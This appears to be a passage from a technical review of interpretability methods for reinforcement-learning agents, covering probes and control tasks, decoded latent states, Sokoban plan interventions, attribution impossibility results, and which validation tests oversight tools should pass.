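But the autoencoder has its own encoder, which takes the game's frames as input. As Pandev describes the method, it uses nothing from inside the agents' networks. Scrambling an agent's weights after it had collected its frames would not have changed the reconstructions. They may show how varied or hard to compress each agent's frames were, but they can't show what the agent represented or focused on.

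In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) decoded real latent states. They fitted a lightweight decoder to the frozen latent states of two rival world models to judge whether the states captured "sufficient spatial and semantic information". For each task, they show one held-out frame decoded at several points in the decoder's training, and the images get steadily more accurate.

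The latent states stayed the same, so all of that improvement came from changes in the decoder. The final images may well depend on information in the latent states, since a decoder alone can't determine where an agent is in a new frame. But without an average frame or an untrained encoder for comparison, a reader can't tell how much the world model's training contributed to them.

### Random labels and selectivity

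Researchers who study language models found the same problem with probes. If a probe accurately predicts from a network's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, the network may represent that distinction, or the probe may have learned to make it during its own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appears. Nothing about language determines these tags, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

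| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent memorising, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

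A similar test would work for image decoders. Someone could assign each CoinRun level a random colour and train the decoder to add a square of that colour to the corner of its image. If the decoder drew the right colour for new frames from thousands of levels it was trained on, it must be able to identify a level from the latent state and reproduce the colour it learned for that level. It could then reproduce the level's scenery in the same way, so the scenery in its pictures would be poor evidence that the latent state contained each detail.

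A control has to match the shortcut a probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right result. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

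Similarly, a probe could appear to detect coins in ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end, by detecting the end of the level. To test for this, a researcher could use levels with moved coins, shuffle the "coin visible" labels among frames from the same stage of a level, and check whether the probe does better with the real labels.

Selectivity also depends on the representation being probed. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that linear probes of the same design were 71.2% accurate on random tags when reading ELMo's first layer and 65.2% when reading the second. The first layer must therefore have made individual words easier to identify.

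*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Random-label tests like this one, called control tasks, are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them as a baseline. But a low selectivity score is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof that the accuracy came entirely from the probe.

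### Encoders that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the probe and replaces the trained encoder with an untrained one. Anand and colleagues did this for 22 Atari games. They used the games' source code to find where the console's memory stored facts such as the score and the positions of objects. They then froze each encoder and trained linear probes to predict those facts from its 256 output numbers.

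The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A probe that makes no mistakes scores 1. The frames came from agents that moved at random.

| Game | Always guessing the most common value | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to redraw frames | Encoder trained on the facts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
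| Bowling | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Boxing | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Demon Attack | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Training the encoder to redraw frames raised its score in Breakout by only 0.06, from 0.51 with random weights to 0.57. Without that comparison, the 0.57 would make training look more useful than it was. In Freeway, the same training lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.01, which is no better than guessing.

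A linear probe works well on an untrained encoder because random filters scramble an image but keep most of its information, and the probe learns to unscramble some of it. An image decoder is usually much larger than a linear probe, so it should be able to unscramble more. If a decoder draws a sharp Breakout wall from a trained agent's latent states, fitting the same decoder to an untrained copy of the agent would show whether that wall is just as sharp.

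Hewitt and Liang found something similar in language. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on a network with an untrained layer for combining words, and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on memorising individual words. Comparing accuracy with an untrained network and measuring selectivity can therefore give different impressions, so both are worth doing.

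### Is it arbitrary to prefer simple decoders?

These results seem to favour small decoders, which can't memorise or invent as much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that this imposes "artificial constraints" on the measurement. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R holds about some fact T, the natural quantity is the mutual information,

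I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

which is how much uncertainty about T disappears once R is known. A probe can only give a lower estimate of this quantity, apart from sampling error, and a better probe gives a closer one. A researcher who restricts the probe is choosing a worse estimate. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

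The awkward implication of this argument is that a perfect probe reveals something about language but nothing about the network if the network never gives two different inputs exactly the same representation. The input could then in principle be recovered from the representation, so the representation holds exactly as much information about T as the input does.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If neither a trained encoder nor an untrained one maps two different frames to the same latent state, the best possible decoder could reconstruct every frame perfectly from either encoder's output. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make some information easier to extract, and they think researchers should study this instead. But they point out that ease of extraction is hard to define, and they don't offer a definition.

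Counting only the simplest probes doesn't work either. *Pareto Probing*, a follow-up by Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), shows that random vectors and codes that merely identify each word then almost always seem to contain more grammatical information than BERT, a capable language model. This happens because a word's identity is usually enough to guess its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else. *Pareto Probing* therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity and comparing the whole curves. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores accuracy and complexity together, and reports that this method needs less tuning than selectivity does.

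To test how much of a decoded image comes from the decoder, one could train decoders of several sizes on the outputs of the trained encoder and of an untrained one, then plot how accurately each decoder recovers the ball's position. If the trained encoder's advantage is large for small decoders and shrinks as they grow, training probably made the ball's position easier to extract. A single decoded picture gives only one point on one of these curves, which isn't enough to make this comparison.

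With agents, another, less arbitrary way to choose the decoder's size is to match it to the part of the policy that extracts information from the latent state. In the Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied, a single linear layer turns the latent state into action scores, so a linear probe is a fair test of what that layer could easily extract. A linear probe would be less suitable for MuZero, which runs the latent state through further networks and a search.

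The right decoder size also depends on the claim. Finding the ball's position with a small decoder is better evidence that the agent has easy access to it than finding it with a large one. But a small decoder's failure is weak evidence that the latent state lacks the ball's position, so anyone making that claim should try a large decoder trained specifically to find the ball.

### Perfect pictures of unused facts

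A decoded image can pass all these checks even if the policy uses none of what it shows, as with the toy Pong agent's scoreboard. In the simplest case, the encoder just copies the frame, so that z = o, and the decoder copies it back. The decoder's error is then zero, far lower than that of the average frame, and shuffling the latent states ruins its pictures, as it should.

In real systems, an agent can perform poorly even when a decoder reconstructs the scene well. Barbeau and colleagues decoded several world models, including LeWorldModel, which they had trained for their own tests. In their two-room task, its planner succeeded in 20% of the shortest trips and none of the longer ones, even though the decoder learned to redraw the scene. The planner may have failed because its predictions went wrong over many steps, which a reconstruction of the current frame wouldn't show.

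Their own planner is a harder case, because its actions depend on the latent states shown in the decoded pictures. It predicts a series of subgoals from an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon", then searches for actions that bring the agent's predicted latent states close to them. In a grid world with deadly water, it succeeded 78% of the time with five subgoals and never with one. The subgoals clearly matter, but this experiment doesn't show whether the knight, the water or something else in the decoded subgoal steered the agent, because the planner measures closeness over all the numbers in the latent state together.

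A detail missing from the latent state can be more conclusive. Suppose decoders trained on camera images can detect whether the warning lamp is lit, but decoders trained on the robot's latent state can't, even when they are larger and have more training data. If the policy receives only that latent state, it almost certainly can't respond to the lamp. Simple probes did poorly on the activations that determined the answer of Huang and Chang's counting network, which is a reason to try hard to decode a detail before concluding that it is missing.

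## Decoding an agent's map or plan and then altering it

A decoder can recover a fact that the policy ignores, so the best way to test a decoded picture is to change the latent state and watch what the agent does. The CoinRun team did something similar when they edited weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. Two other groups started from richer pictures, a map of a house and a plan for solving a puzzle, and tested whether these affected behaviour.

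### A map in a blind agent's memory

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate digital copies of real houses. Each agent receives its goal as coordinates relative to its starting point, along with its own position and heading. It has no camera or touch sensor, so it can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and not getting as far as usual. Its latent state is the memory of a recurrent network, 3,072 numbers with no spatial layout.

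In unfamiliar houses, the blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. The researchers scored efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counting failed trips as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9%, compared with 83% for an agent with a depth camera. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even with outside help in choosing the better direction at each wall.

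Without memory of earlier observations, the agents almost never reached their destination. Their performance improved as their memory covered more steps, up to about a thousand.

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues froze the agents and trained a decoder to use the final latent state to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the overlap between the drawn and true areas by their combined area. The plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for those decoded from an untrained agent's memory. Training therefore made the memory much more informative about the house, though the decoded plans were still rough.

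The decoder probably supplied some of the decoded map. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Houses have many corridors, so either the agent's network or the decoder could have learned to expect the second wall. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predictions about unvisited areas depend on regularities in how houses are laid out.

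### Giving the memory to a second agent

The more striking test didn't use a picture. After an agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent of the same design and sent that agent on the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed areas the first had never entered. It did equally well on the return trip, so the memory wasn't just a list of moves to repeat.

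Comparing the second agents' 85.0% with the first agent's 62.9% exaggerates the benefit of the memory. Two control groups of second agents started with either a blank memory or the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. Both scored about 72%, 13 points below the agents given the trained memory. Part of the gap between 62.9% and 72% arises because the second agents attempted only trips that the first agent had completed. Leaving out the failed trips would alone raise the first agent's score to about 66%. The 13-point gain is therefore a better estimate of what the memory contributed.

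The shortcuts are strong evidence that the first agent's memory contains useful information about the layout of the house, but they don't prove that this agent navigates by a map. The second agent was trained with rewards for using these memories well, so it is in effect a decoder that produces movements instead of images. The first agent may not use all of the layout information in its memory.

A direct test would alter the memory so that the decoded map shows a wall across an open corridor, then check whether the *original* agent goes around it. The paper doesn't report such a test, nor does it fully explain how the agent builds its map or what else the memory contains.

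The results were less clear for agents with a depth camera, perhaps because an agent that can see walls has less need to remember them. Maps decoded from a trained agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained agent's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%).

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

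In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without the separate world model and built-in search that MuZero has. The agent's network has three layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board and updates them three times before each move.

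Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never, based on what the agent went on to do. Drawing the predictions as arrows gives a picture of the agent's intended route and where it intends to push the boxes.

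Each probe reads the 32 numbers for one square and has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. Probes that read the raw board instead did far worse, but this baseline is easy to beat for a single square, because the contents of one square reveal little about a route. When the researchers gave the probes a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline improved a lot but the probes on the latent state hardly changed. Apparently the network keeps the plan for each square in that square's own numbers.

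The decoded plan also improves when the agent has more time. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves. They then built levels where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to reach that rate when it had length 14. This fits the pictures, in which the arrows gradually extend back from the far end of the corridor.

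In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an agent of the same type sometimes gained this time by walking in circles before touching a box. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.

### From a probe to an intervention

A probe scores each possible answer k by multiplying the numbers g at a square by a list of weights wₖ and adding up the results:

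score = wₖ · g

To make the latent state register answer k more strongly, Bush and colleagues added the weights themselves:

g′ = g + wₖ

The new score is wₖ · g + ‖wₖ‖², so it always goes up. For example, suppose the latent state has two numbers instead of 32. If the weights for "right" are (2, 1) and the latent state is (1, −1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Adding the weights to the latent state gives (3, 0), which raises the score to 6.

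A large enough push will therefore change the decoded arrow whether or not the agent uses it. The experiment is informative only if it also tests whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the toy Pong agent, for instance, a push along the score direction would change the decoded scoreboard but not the paddle's movement.

Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

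| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path. At layer 3, their success rates had a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets, so at least one set must have worked more than 60% of the time. Disturbing the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The layer 3 result for the box's route is much more convincing because random vectors rarely worked on that route.

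Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. In a set of 200 levels with the corridor trap, the agent failed every level unless it had extra time. When Bush and colleagues added the right intended move to its latent state, it could solve levels it had failed. But the effect depended on the layer. At layer 2, adding the agent's own step into the corridor worked well, while adding the correct push for the box worked no better than adding random vectors.

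### Easy to decode, hard to steer with

Bush and colleagues designed their levels by hand so that there were two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2024, using standard levels from the hardest set. They also made a more careful change. Instead of adding a probe's whole weight vector p to the latent state h, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen level α:

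h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

The table compares how well their probes predicted each fact with how often changing it had the intended effect on the agent. The F1 scores are out of 100. In the last column, a change counts as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

| Fact | Probe's F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
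| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

The last two facts are fairly easy to decode but not very useful for steering the agent. Someone who judged the probes by their predictions would have expected all three facts to matter.

Bush and colleagues reported success rates of over 90%, well above the low figure for the agent's direction, but they blocked the short path along its whole length, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the agent's current square. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually dropped a bad plan and formed a better one. They suspect that the unchanged squares still contained information that contradicted the edit.

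### Reading the plan without a probe

The low figure may also be partly due to the probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the agent's latent state, 32 in each layer, and found that many could be read directly. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means a box there will go right. They call these *path channels*.

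Changing the path channels for boxes redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a "predictive, not causal" representation, because the trained probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That explanation is reasonable for the agent's movement but goes too far for boxes, where the two methods differ by less than four points and each figure has a margin of error of more than two.

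They also reached 99.7% with channels that hold the next move. This is less impressive than it looks, because those channels feed the part of the network that chooses the action, so overriding the move there doesn't require changing the plan.

A removal test gave stronger evidence that the agent relies on the path channels in normal play. The researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

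The 2025 paper then traces how the plan forms. Small filters in the network extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same filters carry these back along the path, which erases it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This account makes predictions that go beyond any one decoded picture. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels should leave both routes active, and it did. If the filters extend the plan, strengthening them should help the agent plan longer paths. After the researchers multiplied them by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

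### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can fail because it is too strong. When Bush and colleagues scaled up the vectors they added, success first rose and then fell, probably because the latent state no longer resembled anything from normal play. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that very strong changes made the agent act at random.

A more awkward possibility is that an intervention succeeds through a path the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its latent state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

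y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. In normal use, only the third carries x to the output.

The network's latent state is (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Suppose an experimenter treats h₁ and h₂ as a single direction, (1, 1, 0), and replaces the first run's value along it with the second run's. The latent state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The change produces this output by using variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is otherwise never active, even though the experimenter seems to have found where the network stores x.

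Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences where it must predict which of two people receives something. They searched for directions where swapping in values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model favoured the wrong name on average.

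| What they swapped | Inside one layer | In the main stream between layers |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part that later computation ignores, like h₁ in the tiny network. Removing it should barely weaken the effect of a direction that the model really uses. The direction in the main stream passed this test, but the one inside the layer lost most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

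In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that such directions are illusions. They apply the same test to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct answer in the tiny network. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction is also disconnected. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that the network does use.

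Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping the direction inside the layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to an answer, so a large shift from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same.

The reply is right that removing the disconnected part can't settle the matter by itself. The bottom row of the table is harder to dismiss. If that layer normally passed information about which name came first to the rest of the model, replacing all its activations should have had a clear effect in the same direction, unless other parts of the network compensated. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, explaining why an agent acted requires knowing which path carried the information before anyone intervened.

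The Sokoban results are less exposed to this problem. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to predict, whereas Makelov and colleagues found their suspect direction by searching for whatever would change the output. Something that never varies in normal play doesn't help prediction, so training does little to make a probe include it. The removal test on the path channels also helps, because erasing information can't work by activating an unused pathway. Another useful check would be to copy in latent states from real games in which the agent had planned the long route, instead of adding artificial vectors.

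### What the Sokoban account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. Some of these may do something useful, since erasing the group that includes them made the agent perform slightly worse.

It is also unclear how far the agent compares plans by their expected reward. The 2024 paper found no sign of this and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in that sense. The 2025 paper found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, which looks more like search. But the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though the agent received a small penalty for each step in training. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

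Both agents come from simulated worlds that suit this kind of analysis, especially Sokoban. The Sokoban network has a set of numbers for each square, so researchers can find the plan for a square and edit it there. The blind agents' memory has no such layout, so moving one wall in it would require first working out which of the 3,072 numbers to change. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other networks and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

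## What a tool for overseeing agents should have to show

The seven cases gave mixed results, partly because people made different claims about the pictures.

| Tool | Claim people drew from it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps of image classifiers | The map shows what the network learned | Replace the trained weights with random ones | Gradient maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps hardly did |
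| Blur maps of Atari agents | Bright regions drive the agent's moves | Train agents on frames that contain hint pixels | The maps exposed the hints, but barely beat random maps on an ordinary Frostbite agent |
| Saliency maps of Breakout and Amidar agents | The agent aims at tunnels, navigates by the score and avoids nearby enemies | Move the bricks and enemies, and rewrite the score | The experiments supported none of the three explanations |
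| Feature attribution in a CoinRun agent | The agent is after the coin | Move the coin | The agent ran past it |
| Images decoded from MuZero | The images show what the agent plans with | Compare the images with real frames and with the agent's play | The Breakout agent played well although its images had no ball |
| Images from decoders fitted to frozen planners | The image shows what the latent state contains | Compare the decoder with an average frame | LePlanner's decoders won easily, but a good score can hide a missing ball |
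| Maps and plans decoded from navigation and Sokoban agents | The agent uses the map or plan | Copy the memory into a second agent, or edit the plan | The second agents took shortcuts, and the Sokoban agent often changed its route |

Showing that a picture depends on the network takes much less evidence than showing that it explains an action, so the test should fit the claim. Someone who uses saliency maps only to get ideas for experiments can skip most of the tests below, but anyone who would keep a robot running because its map looks normal needs nearly all of them.

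| Claim about the picture | What the tool has to show | It passes if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects what the network learned | Its output depends on the trained weights | Scrambling the relevant layers changes the picture more than slight noise in the input does | Little computing for a map, but a decoder needs refitting |
| It reveals something the agent stores | It beats a baseline with no access to the trained agent | It recovers chosen facts more accurately than the same tool fitted to an untrained copy | Training the tool twice |
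| It identifies what the agent responds to | It predicts behaviour when the world changes | Predictions written down in advance are right more often than those of people who only watched the agent | A simulator or editable images, and many runs |
| The agent uses what the picture depicts | Altering the depicted content alters the action | Edits change the action as predicted much more often than random edits of the same size | Access to the latent state, and knowing where to edit it |
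| It would expose a flaw nobody suspects | It finds planted flaws without hints | Users pick out the flawed agents in a mixed set and rarely accuse sound ones | Training dozens of agents |
| It improves oversight | It helps people judge better than watching the agent does | People with the pictures beat a separate group that spends the same time on plain videos | Recruiting two groups of people |

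### Scrambled weights and baselines

Scrambling a network's weights and checking whether the picture changes takes so little effort that there is rarely a good reason to skip the test. Binder and colleagues think the test is too strict when people use it to rank methods, because even a faithful map can stay partly the same. Yona and Greenfeld worry that it is too weak, because both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed a careful version of it. Neither objection rules out using the test to reject a picture that doesn't change at all.

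The result of the baseline test depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Comparing the agent with an untrained copy shows what training added, while comparing it with a decoder that receives the raw frame shows how much of the available information the agent kept. Most latent states will do worse than the raw frame because the encoder discards detail, so beating the raw frame is too strict a requirement for the claim that an agent stores the ball's position. Pimentel and colleagues would also object to weakening the decoder to change the result.

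But beating the untrained copy doesn't show that the agent *uses* the ball's position. Liao and Cao's probe recovered a pendulum's energy almost perfectly from a network whose predictions ignored it. To show use, someone has to change something and see whether it affects the output.

### Shifting the road in front of a steering network

Atrey and colleagues propose testing explanations based on saliency maps by changing the game. This test can be too strict on the map, since a prediction may fail only because the reader's theory was too broad, as with the Breakout tunnel. It can also be too weak, since it is easy to predict correctly that an agent will do worse if the highlighted object changes. Blüml and colleagues found that many small changes hurt Atari agents. A fair test also includes a change that shouldn't matter according to the explanation, as when Beylier and colleagues recoloured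 the score display as well as the bricks.

Outside a simulator, researchers can't slide the bricks sideways, but they can edit recorded images. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) did this in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* with PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that has steered a real car. PilotNet receives an image from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. It learned from images paired with a human driver's steering. Five convolutional layers process the image, and three more layers turn the result into a steering command.

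The mapping method uses only the convolutional layers. It averages the feature maps in each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats until it reaches the image. The maps highlighted lane markings and the bases of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge.

Bojarski and colleagues then shifted the highlighted pixels, plus a 30-pixel margin, sideways and left the rest of the image in place. If these regions control the steering, shifting them should change it almost as much as shifting the whole image. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large as when they shifted everything, and it grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting only the rest of the image had a much smaller effect.

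This is fairly good evidence, but the researchers chose the margin by trial and error, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. If the regions covered most of the road, the result is less surprising. Shifting random regions of the same size would have been a useful control. The median could also hide individual images where the map was wrong, which are the ones an accident investigator would care about.

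PilotNet's map would fail the scrambled-weights test for the network's last three layers. The map doesn't use those layers, so randomizing them would ruin the steering but leave the map identical. The map shows where the network's visual features were strongest. Only the shifting experiment showed that these were mostly the regions that steered the car. Anyone who retrained the last three layers would need to repeat that experiment, even if the maps looked the same.

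### What an impossibility theorem leaves possible

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a popular family of attribution methods can't, in general, replace such experiments. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which scores features by their Shapley values.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get by itself. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the network could behave differently inside and outside that range, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

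A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a robot's braking depends on the brightness b of a warning lamp, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 now. Compare two possible networks:

f(b) = b and g(b) = 3b − 2b².

f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 now, so any complete method gives the lamp a score of 1 in both. If the lamp brightens to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g falls to 0.88. The user therefore can't tell from the score whether a brighter lamp means more braking or less.

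Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of two success rates. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the network has it, and *specificity* is the chance of ruling it out when the network doesn't. For a user who relies only on the scores, in the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who is guaranteed to detect an effect at least 90% of the time must also report it at least 90% of the time for some networks that don't have it, which is no better than guessing.

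The scores may be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores revealed if the output was sensitive to a feature, and which way a small change in the feature would move the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they may understate how well the methods work for something the size of a ball or a paddle.

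The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. It also doesn't stop anyone from changing the feature and running the network again. If a user tries n random changes to one feature, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the largest change of interest, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features that may interact, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

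Running the network 20,000 times is practical for a small agent because each run doesn't require playing a whole game. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could check every combination of pixels this way. A saliency map may still be useful for choosing which few features to test.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that this result offers no clear way forward, which is a bit unfair given the advice to query the network directly. Its own theorem is that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the features include a correlated group, so it proposes scoring groups instead. For the braking agent that computes max(A, B), a single score of 1 for the traffic light and the brake lights together would be correct, but it still wouldn't show that either cue is enough by itself.

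### Edits that work and edits that fail

A decoded map or plan can be tested by editing the latent state, much as a saliency map can be tested by changing the input. Makelov and colleagues consider a successful edit insufficient evidence because it can act through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They propose an extra check, but Wu and colleagues consider it too strict because it rejects some directions that the network does use.

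A practical compromise is to combine two edits that suit the Sokoban agent. One copies in a latent state from a real episode with a different plan, and the other erases the plan. If both change the agent's behaviour as predicted, the plan is unlikely to be irrelevant.

An edit to the latent state that doesn't change the action is harder to interpret, because the state may hold other copies of the same fact. To claim that an agent doesn't use something, such as a person's skin colour, an overseer should therefore also change it in the input and check that the action stays the same.

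### Unknown flaws and false alarms

The tests so far start with a definite question, but overseers also hope that a picture will reveal problems they haven't thought of. Planted flaws are the closest available substitute for such problems, though the objection that *A Differentiable Atari VCS* raised to the hint pixels applies to all planted flaws. It would help to plant several kinds, such as a small mark, a blurred background and a misleading relationship between two objects. It would also help not to tell users which kinds to expect.

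A tool has to be tested on sound agents as well as flawed ones, because false alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are flawed, and a tool flags 90% of the flawed agents and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 45 flawed agents and 190 sound ones, so only 19% of its warnings will be right. Overseers would probably soon ignore them.

Cardozo and colleagues might object that such a test is too strict, since their second network detected flaws from maps that would look normal to people. If a program will read the maps, it makes sense to test that program instead of people. But a program trained on known flaws has to be tested on kinds of flaws that were not in its training.

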